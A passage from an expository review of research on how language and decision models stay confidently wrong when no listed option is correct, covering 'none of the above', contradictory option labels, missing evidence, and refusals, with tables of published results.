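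The probabilities behind the yes/no answers fit this account. Llama 3 8B gave "yes" a mean probability of 0.164 when it accepted a right option and 0.163 when it accepted one of the strongest wrong options. In three other open models, the figure for wrong options was 84% to 96% of the figure for right ones. The probabilities are all low because the models spread them over every word they could write next, so only the comparison is informative. However, the wrong options are a selected group, because the calculation leaves out those that the model rejected.

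### How little confidence changes

A model can remain confident after the right answer is removed. Suppose it gives the news report, which is the right answer, a score of 8, the documentary 5, and the vlog and the tutorial 2 each (invented numbers). Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 0.95 for the news report. If the news report is removed and the other scores stay the same, the documentary gets 0.91. Adding "none of the above" with a score of 2 lowers that only to 0.87. With just the three wrong options, confidence would fall to 0.33 only if their scores were equal.

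Wang, Lin and colleagues measured confidence in the same way, as the probability of the chosen option's letter after a softmax over the letters on the list. They compared the distribution of confidence on complete lists and on lists where "none of the above" replaced the right answer. The two distributions overlapped heavily in all six models plotted. For two Gemma 3 models, confidence was close to 1.0 for the vast majority of answers on both kinds of list. The probability of "none of the above" was mostly near zero, while the wrong option the model chose got a high probability. The researchers present these results as histograms without averages, so the exact size of the change is unclear.

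In experiments by Tam and colleagues, the mean probability that the text model GPT-4o mini gave its chosen letter fell by 0.03 when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. By subject, the change ranged from a rise of 0.01 in college mathematics to a fall of 0.06 in international law. These averages include questions on which the model correctly chose "none of the above", where high confidence is justified. But the overall fall is tiny compared with the model's error rate on the altered questions, which was about half when it could reason first.

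The video models, released in 2024 and 2025, usually did not choose "none of the above" when it was the correct answer. On the Video-MME collection, the share of these questions on which they chose it ranged from 8% for Gemma 3 4B to 41% for MiMo-VL, although all eleven models got between 52% and 69% of the complete questions right. On a second collection, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 61%, the best result in that format. When nothing in the prompt hinted that the right answer might be missing, no model pointed out that it was missing more than 2.4% of the time.

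The position of "none of the above" also made a difference. With the other options shuffled, Qwen3-VL 8B chose it 18% of the time when it was listed first, 28% when second, 30% when third and 24% when last. The average is 25%, the same as picking letters at random.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-VL picked "none of the above" on 17% of questions. It did so more often on questions it had answered correctly when the right answer was included. The published odds ratio of 5.5 implies rates of roughly 23% for those questions and 5% for the rest, so the model usually chose a wrong option even on the questions it had answered correctly.

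### Stated confidence and token probability

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) measured models' confidence in the same answers in two ways. They took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, replaced the right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", and put that option in a random position. Each model had to choose a letter and state its confidence as a number. For four of the five models, the researchers also computed the token probability, meaning the probability of the chosen letter relative to the other three.

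| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Stated confidence, complete list | Stated confidence, answer removed | Token probability, answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 0.81 | 0.69 | not available |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.66 |

Stated confidence and token probability agree on average for the GPT-4o models but differ greatly for the two open models. Llama 3's stated confidence was 97%, while its token probability was 0.28, barely above the chance level of 0.25. A threshold of 0.8 would have accepted nearly all of its answers if applied to stated confidence and rejected nearly all of them if applied to token probability.

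Llama 3's mean token probability of 0.28 does not establish that the model internally detected the missing answer. The study gives no token probabilities for lists that included the right answer, so the mean may have been just as low there. A mean of 0.28 implies either that the model split its probability almost evenly nearly every time, or that it often wrote a letter other than the most probable one.

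The wording of the extra option is also a problem, because it says the information is insufficient when the questions give enough information but leave out the correct answer. A doctor who knows the answer and can't find it on the list might well hesitate to choose that option. The low shares in the second column may therefore understate how often the models noticed that something was wrong.

GPT-5 looks better when judged by its confidence, which is a fairer test here. It chose "insufficient information" half as often as GPT-4o did, but its stated confidence dropped by 0.12, more than any other model's. Only 19% of its answers were wrong with a confidence of 0.8 or higher, compared with 43% for GPT-4o and 76% for Mistral. Someone who relies on a confidence threshold would be safer with GPT-5, even though it gave more wrong answers.

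### Confidences that add up to more than 100%

When every option is wrong, a model could state low confidence in all of them, because stated confidences don't have to add up to 1. However, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that models tend to state confidences that are much too high.

Researchers asked six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families about MMLU questions with four options, one of them correct. They presented each option in the conversation as the model's own answer, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was right. The model could reply with a percentage or with a phrase from "very low" to "very high". In another version, the researchers used the probability of the word "true" as the measure of confidence. Since only one option can be right, the four confidences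 should add up to 100%. On average they added up to between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method. When the researchers presented the same options as the user's answers, the totals fell to roughly 135% to 243%.

The right answer was still on these lists, but the totals set a minimum average confidence for the wrong ones. Even if the right option always got 100%, the three wrong options would have shared the remaining 98% to 215%, an average of 33% to 72% each. Those three options would remain if the right answer were deleted. A test on GPT-5.2, from late 2025, also found that the model was more confident in its own answers than in the user's, by 8 to 22 percentage points, so the bias is not confined to small open models.

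### Questions about things that don't exist

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Imagination*, used questions that never had a right answer. They asked one model to make up a concept and write a multiple-choice question about it, marking one option as correct. A second model then answered the question without seeing which option was marked and with the options in a new order. One question asks which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the sacred texts of the Zorban faith, and offers a convergence of five stars, a dance of solar serpents, an eclipse of twin moons and a rising blue comet.

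Thirteen models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families wrote 8,840 questions in 17 subjects and answered each other's. They picked the option marked as correct 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. For half of the questions, the model writing the question first wrote a textbook paragraph about its concept. The answering model never saw this paragraph, but the rate of picking the marked option rose to 86% on those questions.

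The models could have refused, and some did. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of the questions written without a paragraph. On average, though, the models answered 89% of those and 98% of the others, although the prompt made no provision for refusing. (An open question about the Zorban faith would rest on a false premise in the same way.)

The experiment measured agreement, not confidence, but people often use agreement as a substitute for confidence. A support desk might send a doubtful message to three models and trust their answer if they all choose the same department. The models in the experiment chose the same option far more often than chance even when every option was wrong, so three models choosing sales for the journalist's message wouldn't show that it belongs there.

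### Surface cues, training and relative plausibility

Some of the agreement on invented concepts comes from surface cues. In questions written after a paragraph, the marked option was often the longest. Sometimes only one option repeated all or part of the invented word from the question. The researchers tried to answer 340 of the questions themselves, using any clues they could find, and got 35% right without a paragraph and 55% with one. Always choosing the option whose text was most predictable to four open models gave similar results, at 32% to 34% and 49% to 56%. These scores are above chance but well below the models' 54% and 86%.

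Similar training probably explains much of the rest. Models agreed more with their own family on the questions written without a paragraph. Older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, trained on much less text, scored at or just above chance, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did well even before their training as chatbots. This suggests that the text recent models learn from matters, though the older models' low scores may also reflect their poor performance on multiple-choice exams in general. The models can't simply have memorised the answers, because Zhou and colleagues searched the web for the invented concepts and found nothing relevant for more than 90% of them. The models must therefore generalise from their training in similar ways.

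Relative plausibility is the more useful explanation for exam questions with the answer removed. It predicts that a missing answer will be hardest to notice when a wrong option closely resembles it, and Wang, Lin and colleagues found this pattern. In questions about the order and timing of events in a video, the wrong options were closer in meaning to the right one (average similarity of 0.78, against 0.66 for other questions). Qwen3-VL chose "none of the above" on 17% of all questions, but on only 9% of those about perceiving time and 2% of those that required reasoning about it.

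Showing the models more frames of each video made them more accurate when the right answer was listed but less likely to detect when it was missing. The researchers suspect that extra detail helps a model match the video to an option without prompting it to check whether any option is correct. Telling Qwen3-VL to check each option against the video before answering raised its detection rate from 17% to 48%, so it had some of the necessary knowledge but didn't use it when answering in the usual way.

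Some models choose an answer even when no option is plausible. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models sums with only random nouns as options, such as "chair" and "apple", and told them to answer only with a letter. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku always picked a noun, while Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math 7B always refused. How the models rank the nouns as answers can't explain this difference, which must have more to do with how strictly each model follows the instruction.

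Training can make a model more or less likely to reject the options when all of them are wrong. Given two wrong numbers as options and no warning, the original Qwen2-Math 7B objected or gave the correct sum 99% of the time, while the version trained on human preferences did so 16% of the time. In the DeepSeekMath family, the rate fell from 92% to 12% after training on instructions, then rose to 100% after further training on preferences.

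Training directly on altered questions also helps, but it has a drawback. When Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B this way, its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% where "none of the above" was right, but fell from 64% to 55% where it was wrong. The model had become more likely to choose that option in general, and only somewhat better at telling when it was right.

### The reply from test-taking convention

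Students expect one of the options in a multiple-choice exam to be right. A student who can't find her answer on the list assumes that she has made a mistake, or that the examiner is using a looser definition, and picks the closest option. On this view, a model that chooses "embryo" when "fetus" is missing is responding appropriately to the kind of task it was given.

Some people also pick an answer when none is correct. Góral and colleagues gave 50 volunteers 27 ordinary questions and three with no correct option. The volunteers averaged 26.5 on the ordinary questions, but 14 of them didn't catch any of the trick questions. Some of the model results also seem to reflect a convention of choosing from the options given. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never objected to a sum with two wrong answers when the prompt gave no hint, but objected 99% of the time when the prompt warned that the answer might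 be missing, so it could evidently detect the problem. The same convention may explain why the video models almost never objected without a hint, and why models answered many of the questions about the Zorban faith.

The reply doesn't work when "none of the above" is on the list, because it is then the best available option and the convention requires choosing it. A defender could say that examiners rarely make it the right answer. Only 2.5% of MMLU questions even offer it. That would justify some reluctance in an unsure model, but it doesn't explain why Llama 3 70B didn't choose "none of the above" three times out of four on questions it had answered correctly in every order of the options.

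The conditional reading of option probabilities doesn't help in these cases either. A list that includes "none of the above" always contains the right answer, so the documentary's probability should be close to zero on either reading.

The yes/no results are even harder to explain by exam habits. Each question covers only one option, so the model doesn't have to choose between options, yet Llama 3 70B still accepted 58% of the wrong ones. Confidences that add up to 200% or 300% are also hard to explain this way, since a student who thinks that only one of four answers can be right has no reason to be 70% sure of each.

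The convention of choosing the least bad option doesn't require confidence in it, since a student can circle that option and admit that it is a guess. Yet Llama 3 and Mistral's stated confidence was close to certainty on the altered medical questions. Warning models that the options might all be wrong doesn't reliably lower their confidence. When Góral and colleagues did this, GPT-4o mini's confidence in its chosen letter fell, but GPT-4o's rose.

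## Decision models given options that do not fit

A language model can reply that no option is correct, even if it rarely does. A decision model normally returns only probabilities for the listed options. In October 2026, Munot sent each of three models, Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions ("Luna" below), more than 34,000 lists with no correct option and measured how they divided the probabilities. His main subject was lists with several correct options.

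### Leftover options and random options

The lists came from three datasets. In MetaTool, the model reads a user's request and picks a software tool that would fulfill it. In HotpotQA, it reads a question and picks the passages that support the answer. In ECtHR, it reads the facts of a human-rights case and picks the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights that the state violated.

One HotpotQA question asks whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. Two of its ten passages give the players' dates of birth. Munot deleted such supporting passages and kept the rest. For this question, that leaves eight passages about tennis tournaments, most of which mention Rubin but don't help answer it. The other two datasets already included examples with no correct option. MetaTool has 995 requests for which none of the listed tools is suitable, and 153 of the 1,000 ECtHR test cases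 involve no violation of any of the ten articles.

Munot also made lists of random options by taking tools or passages from elsewhere in the same dataset. The tennis question might then come with passages about a river, a film and a football club. He didn't do this for the legal cases, which all have the same ten articles to choose from.

### Confidence when every option is wrong

The table gives the mean top probability for each kind of list. Luna's figures leave out the lists it refused to answer.

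| Wrong options | Options per list | Chance | Jev | Liquid d1 | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tools | probably 5 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Random passages | probably 5 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Leftover tools | 10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Leftover passages | 8 | 0.125 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Legal articles | 10 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The datasets determine the lengths of the leftover lists, though a few HotpotQA lists are shorter. Munot doesn't state the length of the random lists. He sent five random lists for each example, and in his experiment with identical copies of a correct option he used lists of five in five different orders, so a length of five is a reasonable guess.

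Every mean is more than twice the chance level, and the highest are more than eight times that level. Jev's rescaled confidence, which is 0 at chance, would be 0.48 for its random passages (0.58 in the table) and 0.81 for the legal articles (0.83 in the table). He and colleagues' formula is linear for a fixed number of options, so one can apply it directly to a mean.

Even when the options were random tools that had nothing to do with the request, Jev's mean confidence was 0.78, almost the same as for the leftover tools. Jev gives very little probability to an irrelevant option when a relevant one is available. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, an unrelated news topic got at most 0.1% of the probability when the right label was also on the list. But when all the options are irrelevant, one of them still gets most of the probability.

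Another of Munot's experiments shows that confidence depends little on whether a HotpotQA list contains a supporting passage. He deleted only the supporting passage with the higher probability. The remaining one got a mean probability of 0.66 from Jev, 0.68 from Liquid d1 and 0.60 from Luna. When he deleted both, the passage that each model chose got 0.61, 0.67 and 0.65. Models sometimes gave another passage the highest probability even when a supporting one was present, so their mean confidence on lists with one supporting passage was at least as high as the first three figures. Deleting both may therefore have lowered confidence more than these figures suggest. Still, a threshold low enough to accept most lists with one supporting passage would probably accept many with none.

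The legal cases help answer the objection that it is unfair to judge calibration on questions selected because every answer is wrong. The 153 cases with no violated article were not constructed for this purpose, and they make up 15% of the test set. Liquid d1's calibration error was only 0.01 on the 655 cases with exactly one violated article. On the 153 with none, its mean confidence was 0.87 and its accuracy was zero. Over all 808 cases, mean confidence therefore exceeds accuracy by about 0.16, and the calibration error must be at least that large. A user could rely on the 0.01 figure only if they knew in advance which cases involve a violation.

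### How many answers were at chance

A mean of 0.58 doesn't reveal how many answers were at chance. If all of Jev's answers on random passages had a top probability of 0.58, none was at chance. But some could have been even splits, at 0.20 each, while the others had a top probability of 1. If f is the share of even splits, then

0.20 × f + 1 × (1 − f) = 0.58

which gives f = 0.525. The share of answers exactly at chance was therefore between zero and just over half. The maximum is always 1 minus the mean rescaled confidence, so it is only 19% for Jev on the legal articles. It is highest for Liquid d1 on random passages, at 64%.

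Similar reasoning gives the minimum share of answers that would pass a threshold. If a model's mean confidence is 0.87, at least 35% of its answers must have been above 0.8, because the others were at most 0.8 and no answer can exceed 1. This applies to Liquid d1 on the legal articles and to the lists that Luna answered. For Jev, with a mean of 0.83, the minimum is 15%. The true shares could be much higher.

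Narrowing these ranges would require running the experiment again, because Munot published his code and the instructions he sent, but not the models' saved responses. A rerun would be cheap for Jev, since the team that added irrelevant options made about 300,000 calls to it for less than $7. For the other two models, a rerun might not reproduce the results, because Liquid AI and OpenAI don't publish version numbers for them.

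### Adding "none of the above"

Munot also gave the models lists of wrong options with "none of the above" added as the only correct choice. The table shows how often the models chose it.

| Other options | Jev | Liquid d1 | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tools | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random passages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leftover passages | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Legal articles | 37% | 7% | 17% |

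When "none of the above" was an option, the models almost always picked it over a random tool. Without it, they gave one of the random tools a mean probability of 0.74 to 0.79. They could evidently detect that the tools were unsuitable, but that confidence didn't reflect it. This fits the conditional reading of option probabilities, and it means a caller can't use Jev's 0.78 to decide whether to run the tool.

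The models probably didn't get these scores by choosing "none of the above" every time it was available. In another test, Munot gave them lists that contained the correct tool and ended with the option "None". They chose the correct tool 67% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the tool's position, so they chose "None" at most a third of the time.

The leftover passages are harder to reject than random ones because they resemble a correct answer. A passage about one of Rubin's doubles tournaments shares her name and sport with the question, and the model has to check whether it helps establish her age. Even so, all three models rejected such passages in at least about four out of five lists. They did much better than the language models did when researchers replaced the right answer with "none of the above", though the tasks are very different.

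In the legal cases, at least one article usually looks relevant, because each case reached the court after somebody complained of a violation. To choose "none of the above", the model has to conclude that the state did not violate that article, which is the question the judges had to decide. If a case concerns a slow trial and the model picks the article on fair trials, it has found the right topic but misjudged the outcome. Many of the errors may therefore be legal mistakes. Cases with no violation are also unusual, and someone who knew only their frequency in this dataset would give "none of the above" a probability of 0.15.

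Vague wording may also put "none of the above" at a disadvantage. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, first tested open decision models with one option that stated a specific rule and another that said only "none of the above applies". The models tended to favour the more specific option. For two of the three versions of one model, replacing the catch-all with an explicit denial of the rule removed this tendency. But vague wording can explain only part of the legal result, because "none of the above" did well against passages that were just as specific.

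Munot reports how often the models chose "none of the above", but not how much probability they gave it. If Jev gave it 0.40 and an article 0.45, Munot would count that as a failure, even though the 0.40 would be a useful warning that the list might not contain a correct answer. The 37% for Jev therefore doesn't show how well the option's probability estimates the chance that nothing on the list is right.

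### Refusals

Luna can also refuse a question, returning no probabilities and no reason. It refused 14,420 of the 31,435 lists of random options, or 46%. Jev and Liquid d1 never refused a question.

These refusals seem to depend on whether an option fits. Munot resent one refused request seven times, changing one thing each time. Luna answered when he changed the question to one that a passage fitted, and when he added a fitting passage or "none of the above". It refused only 4% of the lists that were neither random options nor identical copies, a group that included the leftover options. In the test where the list included the correct tool and "None", it refused only two of about 5,600 requests.

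The total of 31,435 combines 21,460 lists without "none of the above" and 9,975 lists with it. Munot doesn't give separate refusal counts for the two groups. Luna's refusal rate on lists without the option could be anywhere from 21%, if as many refusals as possible were on lists with it, to 67%, if none were. Munot varied only one request, which is weak evidence, but the result suggests that the true rate is nearer the top of this range.

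Luna's mean confidence of 0.71 to 0.79 on random options therefore covers only the lists it answered. It is not directly comparable with the means for Jev and Liquid d1, which answered every list. If Luna tended to refuse the lists on which it would have been least confident, the refusals raised its mean.

A refusal is more useful to the support desk than a confident wrong answer. If Luna refused the journalist's message, the software could pass it to a person instead of a department. Luna's mean confidence on random options was no better than that of the other two models, but it refused to answer on nearly half of the lists. The desk would still need its threshold for the rest, and Luna's confidence on those was high. Refusals would help much less with the leftover options, which are more like the badly written lists that occur in practice.

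### Labels that contradict their definitions

Options can also be unsuitable because the caller has described them inconsistently. In a request to a decision model, each option has a short label and usually a longer definition. For example, the label "billing" might be defined as "software faults and error messages", and "technical" as "invoices, payments and refunds". A customer's request for a copy of an invoice would then match the label "billing" but the definition of "technical".

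Azizi and colleagues created such conflicts with 833 questions from three public datasets. One dataset is about whether a film review is positive or negative, and the other two are about whether one statement follows from another. They gave each class another class's label but kept its correct definition, and counted an answer as right if it matched the definition. They tested Von and three versions of Laya, all open models that accept the same kind of request as Jev.

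| Model | Labels | Accuracy | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, typed decisions | Normal | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Laya, typed decisions | Contradictory | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Laya, English | Normal | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Laya, English | Contradictory | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Laya, multilingual | Normal | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Laya, multilingual | Contradictory | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
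| Von | Normal | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Von | Contradictory | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.81 |

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For the first version of Laya, it fell from 0.81 to 0.24, so wrong answers usually had higher confidence than right ones. A desk that accepted the confident answers and sent the rest to a person would have tended to accept the wrong answers and send on the right ones.

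This reversal depends on treating the definition as the correct answer. In a question with two options, an answer that is wrong by the definition is right by the label. If all the questions had two options (one dataset has three), scoring by label would change Laya's accuracy from 0.14 to 0.86 and its AUROC from 0.24 to 0.76, both close to its normal results. Laya was mostly answering by label, and its confidence still indicated fairly well whether it had chosen the right label.

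On one reading, these questions have a clear answer, because the caller states the rule in the definition and the label only names the option. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, compare such an option to a cat named "Dog", which is still a cat. The customer who wants an invoice should go to the option defined as handling invoices, whatever its name, and a model can justifiably be confident about that.

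On the other reading, the questions are ill-posed. Someone who receives a form on which "billing" means software faults will suspect a mistake in either the label or the definition. If the caller accidentally swapped two definitions, following them would send the invoice request to the wrong team. The request doesn't show which part is wrong, so a model should be less sure than usual. Azizi and colleagues accept that a reader could call the items under-specified. They rely more on a test with no contradiction, in which only the definitions gave the rule for escalating a support ticket. Laya chose correctly 74% of the time when the labels were "escalate" and "hold", and 89% when they were A and B.

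The reading in which the definition decides has more support, since a caller has nowhere else to explain what an option means. But Laya does badly on both readings. If the definition decides, Laya usually chose the wrong option. If the request is ambiguous, its confidence should have dropped sharply, but it dropped only from 0.40 to 0.34. These confidences appear to be rescaled probabilities, because in a two-option example Von returned a probability of 0.914 with a confidence of 0.828. For two options, the top probability would have dropped only from 0.70 to 0.67.

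Von's results stayed the same because its code writes only each option's definition into the model's input, while Laya's code writes the label followed by the definition. Without retraining either model, Azizi and colleagues removed the labels from Laya's input, and its accuracy on the contradictory questions rose from 0.14 to 0.81. When they added labels to Von's input, its accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.23. On the second reading, leaving out the labels is a disadvantage, because Von can't detect that they contradict the definitions.

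Von also provides a rare example of confidence exactly at chance. When the researchers replaced both definitions with the same placeholder, it returned 0.5 for each option because the two options had become identical in its input. Jev, by contrast, gives unequal probabilities to identical copies of an option. Laya's input still included the labels when the definitions were missing, and it got 86% of the questions right from the labels alone.

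Sun and colleagues tested Jev, which Azizi and colleagues did not, on 1,200 yes/no decisions about invoices, security alerts, customer conversations and the records of AI agents. When they attached the definition of "yes" to the label "no" and vice versa, 32.5% of Jev's decisions changed, and its balanced accuracy, which weights both answers equally, fell from 71% to 52%, about what guessing would achieve. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 changed only 2.1% of its decisions. The yes/no swap changed 77% of Laya's decisions on the same questions, so Jev follows the definitions more than Laya does, but not reliably.

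Sun and colleagues also report an AUC for both models, which measures how well the probability of an option separates cases where the answer is yes from cases where it is no. This is different from the AUROC in the table. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.58 for Jev and from 0.94 to 0.23 for Laya. The paper doesn't report how confident Jev was after the swap. An accuracy near 50% could come from many low-confidence answers, which a confidence threshold would catch, or from confident answers that follow the label in some cases and the definition in others, which a threshold would miss.

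The cause in Jev is also uncertain. According to *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), Azizi and colleagues attribute it to the way the options enter the input and reject an earlier explanation based on the part of the model that scores the options. Their experiments strongly support this account for Laya and Von. Jev's code is closed, but its labels must reach the model in some form, because changing only which label went with which definition altered a third of its decisions.

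## Questions with missing information or a false premise

A list of options can be complete and consistent even when the text doesn't contain enough information to choose between them. If a customer writes only "It happened again, please fix it", the message belongs to one of the four departments but doesn't show which. A classifier can still be justified in being confident that it belongs to billing if most messages like this turn out to be about billing, so the hard part of testing such cases is distinguishing justified guesses from unjustified ones.

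### Texts without the evidence

Jev's confidence can stay high even when the input contains nothing relevant to the answer. Demir (2026) reports this in *Commit or Abstain?*, citing *Beyond Answer Confidence* (2026), an audit of Jev by Shankaranarayana, Runje and Jannink. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) reports another decision model's confidence after the researchers removed the decisive passage from documents and left only boilerplate. With 800 tokens of boilerplate (a token is a word or part of a word), the released version's mean confidence was 0.57. Two fine-tuned versions had means of 0.67 and 0.83, close to their confidence on documents that did contain the evidence.

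On a sentiment question with three options, the released version gave the same answer to 91% of the empty documents, and one of the fine-tuned versions gave a single answer to all of them. Each of the three versions had a different default answer, and at most one of these can be the most common label. At least two of the defaults therefore came from quirks of training, rather than from a sensible guess based on how common each label is, like the one Kang and colleagues' image classifiers drifted towards.

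Confidence figures from different decision models are hard to compare, because the models don't all compute the number in the same way. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, found that several open models use

c = 1 − H(p) / ln K, where H(p) = −Σ p_i ln p_i

H(p) is the entropy, which is largest when the probabilities are all equal. In an example about emergency patients, one model gave its three options probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043 and returned a confidence of 0.63. Jev's formula would give 0.84 for the same probabilities, so the answer would pass a threshold of 0.8 under Jev's formula but not under the other.

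*SanSi* (2026) includes two questions that differ in a single fact. Both use a policy that requires applicants for a rental agreement to be at least 16. When the case states that Elin is 18, all the models shown answer that she is eligible. When it leaves out her age, the target is an even split between "yes" and "no", but a small Qwen model gives "yes" a probability of 0.98, and a larger one gives "no" 0.72. The SanSi model, which processes the input in up to eight loops, gives "yes" 0.97 after the first loop and 0.58 after the last.

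One pair can't show how common this pattern is, and the target of 0.5 is debatable. If nearly everyone who applies to rent something is over 16, the probability of "yes" should be far above 0.5. But an office that requires proof of age would answer "no" until it had the proof. Even so, 0.98 is hard to defend, because the model was almost as confident without Elin's age as with it.

### A missing legal authority

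Demir's own experiment is about lawyers who check citations. American judges often follow a citation with a short parenthesis stating the cited court's holding, meaning what it decided. The CaseHOLD dataset blanks out the parenthesis and offers five holdings, one of them correct. Demir added a sixth option to all 5,314 test questions, saying that none of the holdings was correct. In 1,670 of the questions, chosen at random, Demir also replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

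The language models ran at their lowest reasoning setting and gave an answer without a confidence score. The decision models returned a probability for each option. In the table, AUROC measures how well the probability of "none" separates questions without a correct holding from questions with one.

| Model | Kind | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right | AUROC |
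|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Decision | 30% | 26% | 0.78 |
| Liquid d1-ultra | Decision | 41% | 10% | 0.86 |
| Perplexity pplx-decider | Decision | 57% | 2% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 61% | 10% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language | 38% | 4% | – |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Language | 62% | 7% | – |
| Mistral Small | Language | 65% | 8% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language | 67% | 3% | – |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language | 81% | 3% | – |
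| GPT-4o mini | Language | 86% | 2% | – |

Jev picked a wrong holding less often than pplx-decider and Gemini, but mainly because it chose "none" so often. The rates in the table imply that it chose "none" about 2,120 times and was right in only 55% of those cases. When pplx-decider chose "none", it was right about 92% of the time, and Gemini about 87%. An untrained Qwen3-8B picked a wrong holding even less often than Jev, in 22% of cases, but it also rejected 58% of the lists that did contain the right holding. A low rate of wrong picks is therefore poor evidence that a model can detect when the right holding is missing.

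The probability of "none" can be informative even when another option has a higher probability. pplx-decider chose "none" for 43.5% of the lists without a correct holding. If a user lowers the probability of "none" needed to reject a list, this rises to 57.7%, but the share of lists with a correct holding that are rejected also rises, from 1.8% to 4.2%. Gemini, the best of the language models, recognised 62.2% of the lists without a correct holding while also rejecting 4.2% of the others.

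Jev's calibration error was only 0.06 over all 5,314 questions, although nearly a third of them had no correct holding. This is possible because the sixth option, "none", gives every list a right answer. A caller who includes "none" can get usable probabilities from Jev even when the correct holding is missing, but they are more useful for deciding which answers to check than for accepting Jev's first choice.

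Some of the wrong picks may be excusable. The passage doesn't include the cited opinion, so a model has to infer the holding from the surrounding argument, and a holding from another case may also fit. In one example, a judge declines "at this stage" to introduce a remedy that only looks better in hindsight. All six language models chose the replacement holding, that there is no good reason to treat a claim raised too late differently from a remedy sought too late. Their choice is understandable, because "at this stage" could mean that the request came too late. Three of the four decision models chose "none".

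Disagreement between the two kinds of model is a better warning than either one's answer. On a held-out 70% of the questions, Gemini alone cited a wrong holding 18.4% of the time. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gave the same one, that fell to 9.4%. But the share of questions that went to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

### Options that let a model decline

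Unlike "none of the above", an option such as "I don't know" requires the model to judge whether it can answer the question, as well as whether the listed answers are correct. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) tested both options on MetaMedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Jev chose "none of the above" for 54% of the questions where it was correct. It chose "I don't know or cannot answer" for only 17 of the 162 questions where that was correct, and gave a medical answer to 104 of the 162.

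A hundred of those questions had a false premise because they asked about an organ that doesn't exist. Jev gave a medical answer to 52 of them, chose "none of the above" for 38 and "I don't know" for 10. "None of the above" seems a fair reply when the organ is fictional, since every listed answer is wrong. Counting it together with "I don't know", Jev gave an acceptable reply to 48 of the 100. It gave a medical answer to 52 of the other 62 unanswerable questions, so the questions about the invented organ were easier for it.

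GPT-6 Sol did no better at choosing "I don't know", even though it is a language model that can reason before it answers. It got 94.6% of the answerable questions right but chose "I don't know" for only 8.6% of the questions where that was correct, and for 4.3% with reasoning turned off. Neither model was told that some questions might be unanswerable.

*What Can't Jev Decide?* tested Jev on 738 questions from real tasks, such as sorting bank customers' requests and drawing conclusions from medical abstracts, and let it pass a question to a stronger model if it could not determine the answer reliably. Jev passed on 1.6% of the questions. These included only 3 of the 40 it had answered wrongly without the option. Yet its top probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.94. Passing on the same number of questions, selected by lowest confidence, left 95.5% of the remaining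 answers correct, compared with 94.5% when Jev used the option.

The experiment shows that Jev seldom declines a question that it is about to get wrong. It doesn't show what Jev would do if the evidence were missing, because these questions all had answers and the researchers had excluded those with disputed labels. Jev's behavior may be partly reasonable. Suppose handing off is the right choice only when Jev's own answer would be wrong. If Jev gives its best answer a 60% chance, handing off is right only 40% of the time, so a model that picks the most likely option should still answer. A caller who considers errors serious would still want the question handed off, and can get this by setting a threshold on the probability.

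That threshold is much less useful when the input contains a falsehood. In another test, the researchers gave Jev a log of a user joining and leaving projects, added a one-line summary that left out the last change, and asked which projects the user belonged to at the end. Jev chose the outdated state in 61% to 100% of the questions that offered it, depending on the log. The AUROC of its confidence was 0.83 for errors it made without a summary, but 0.53 for errors after an outdated summary. For logs with two changes it was 0.26, so Jev was usually more confident when it followed the outdated summary than when it didn't.

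Training helped with only one of these problems. The researchers trained open decision models to hand off questions that a similar model had answered wrongly. One of them, Kev-4B, then handed off 47% of its errors on the real tasks, up from 23% before training. On the logs, the trained models handed off 30% to 40% of their own errors, but only 3% to 9% of those caused by an outdated summary.

### Flawed questions put to language models

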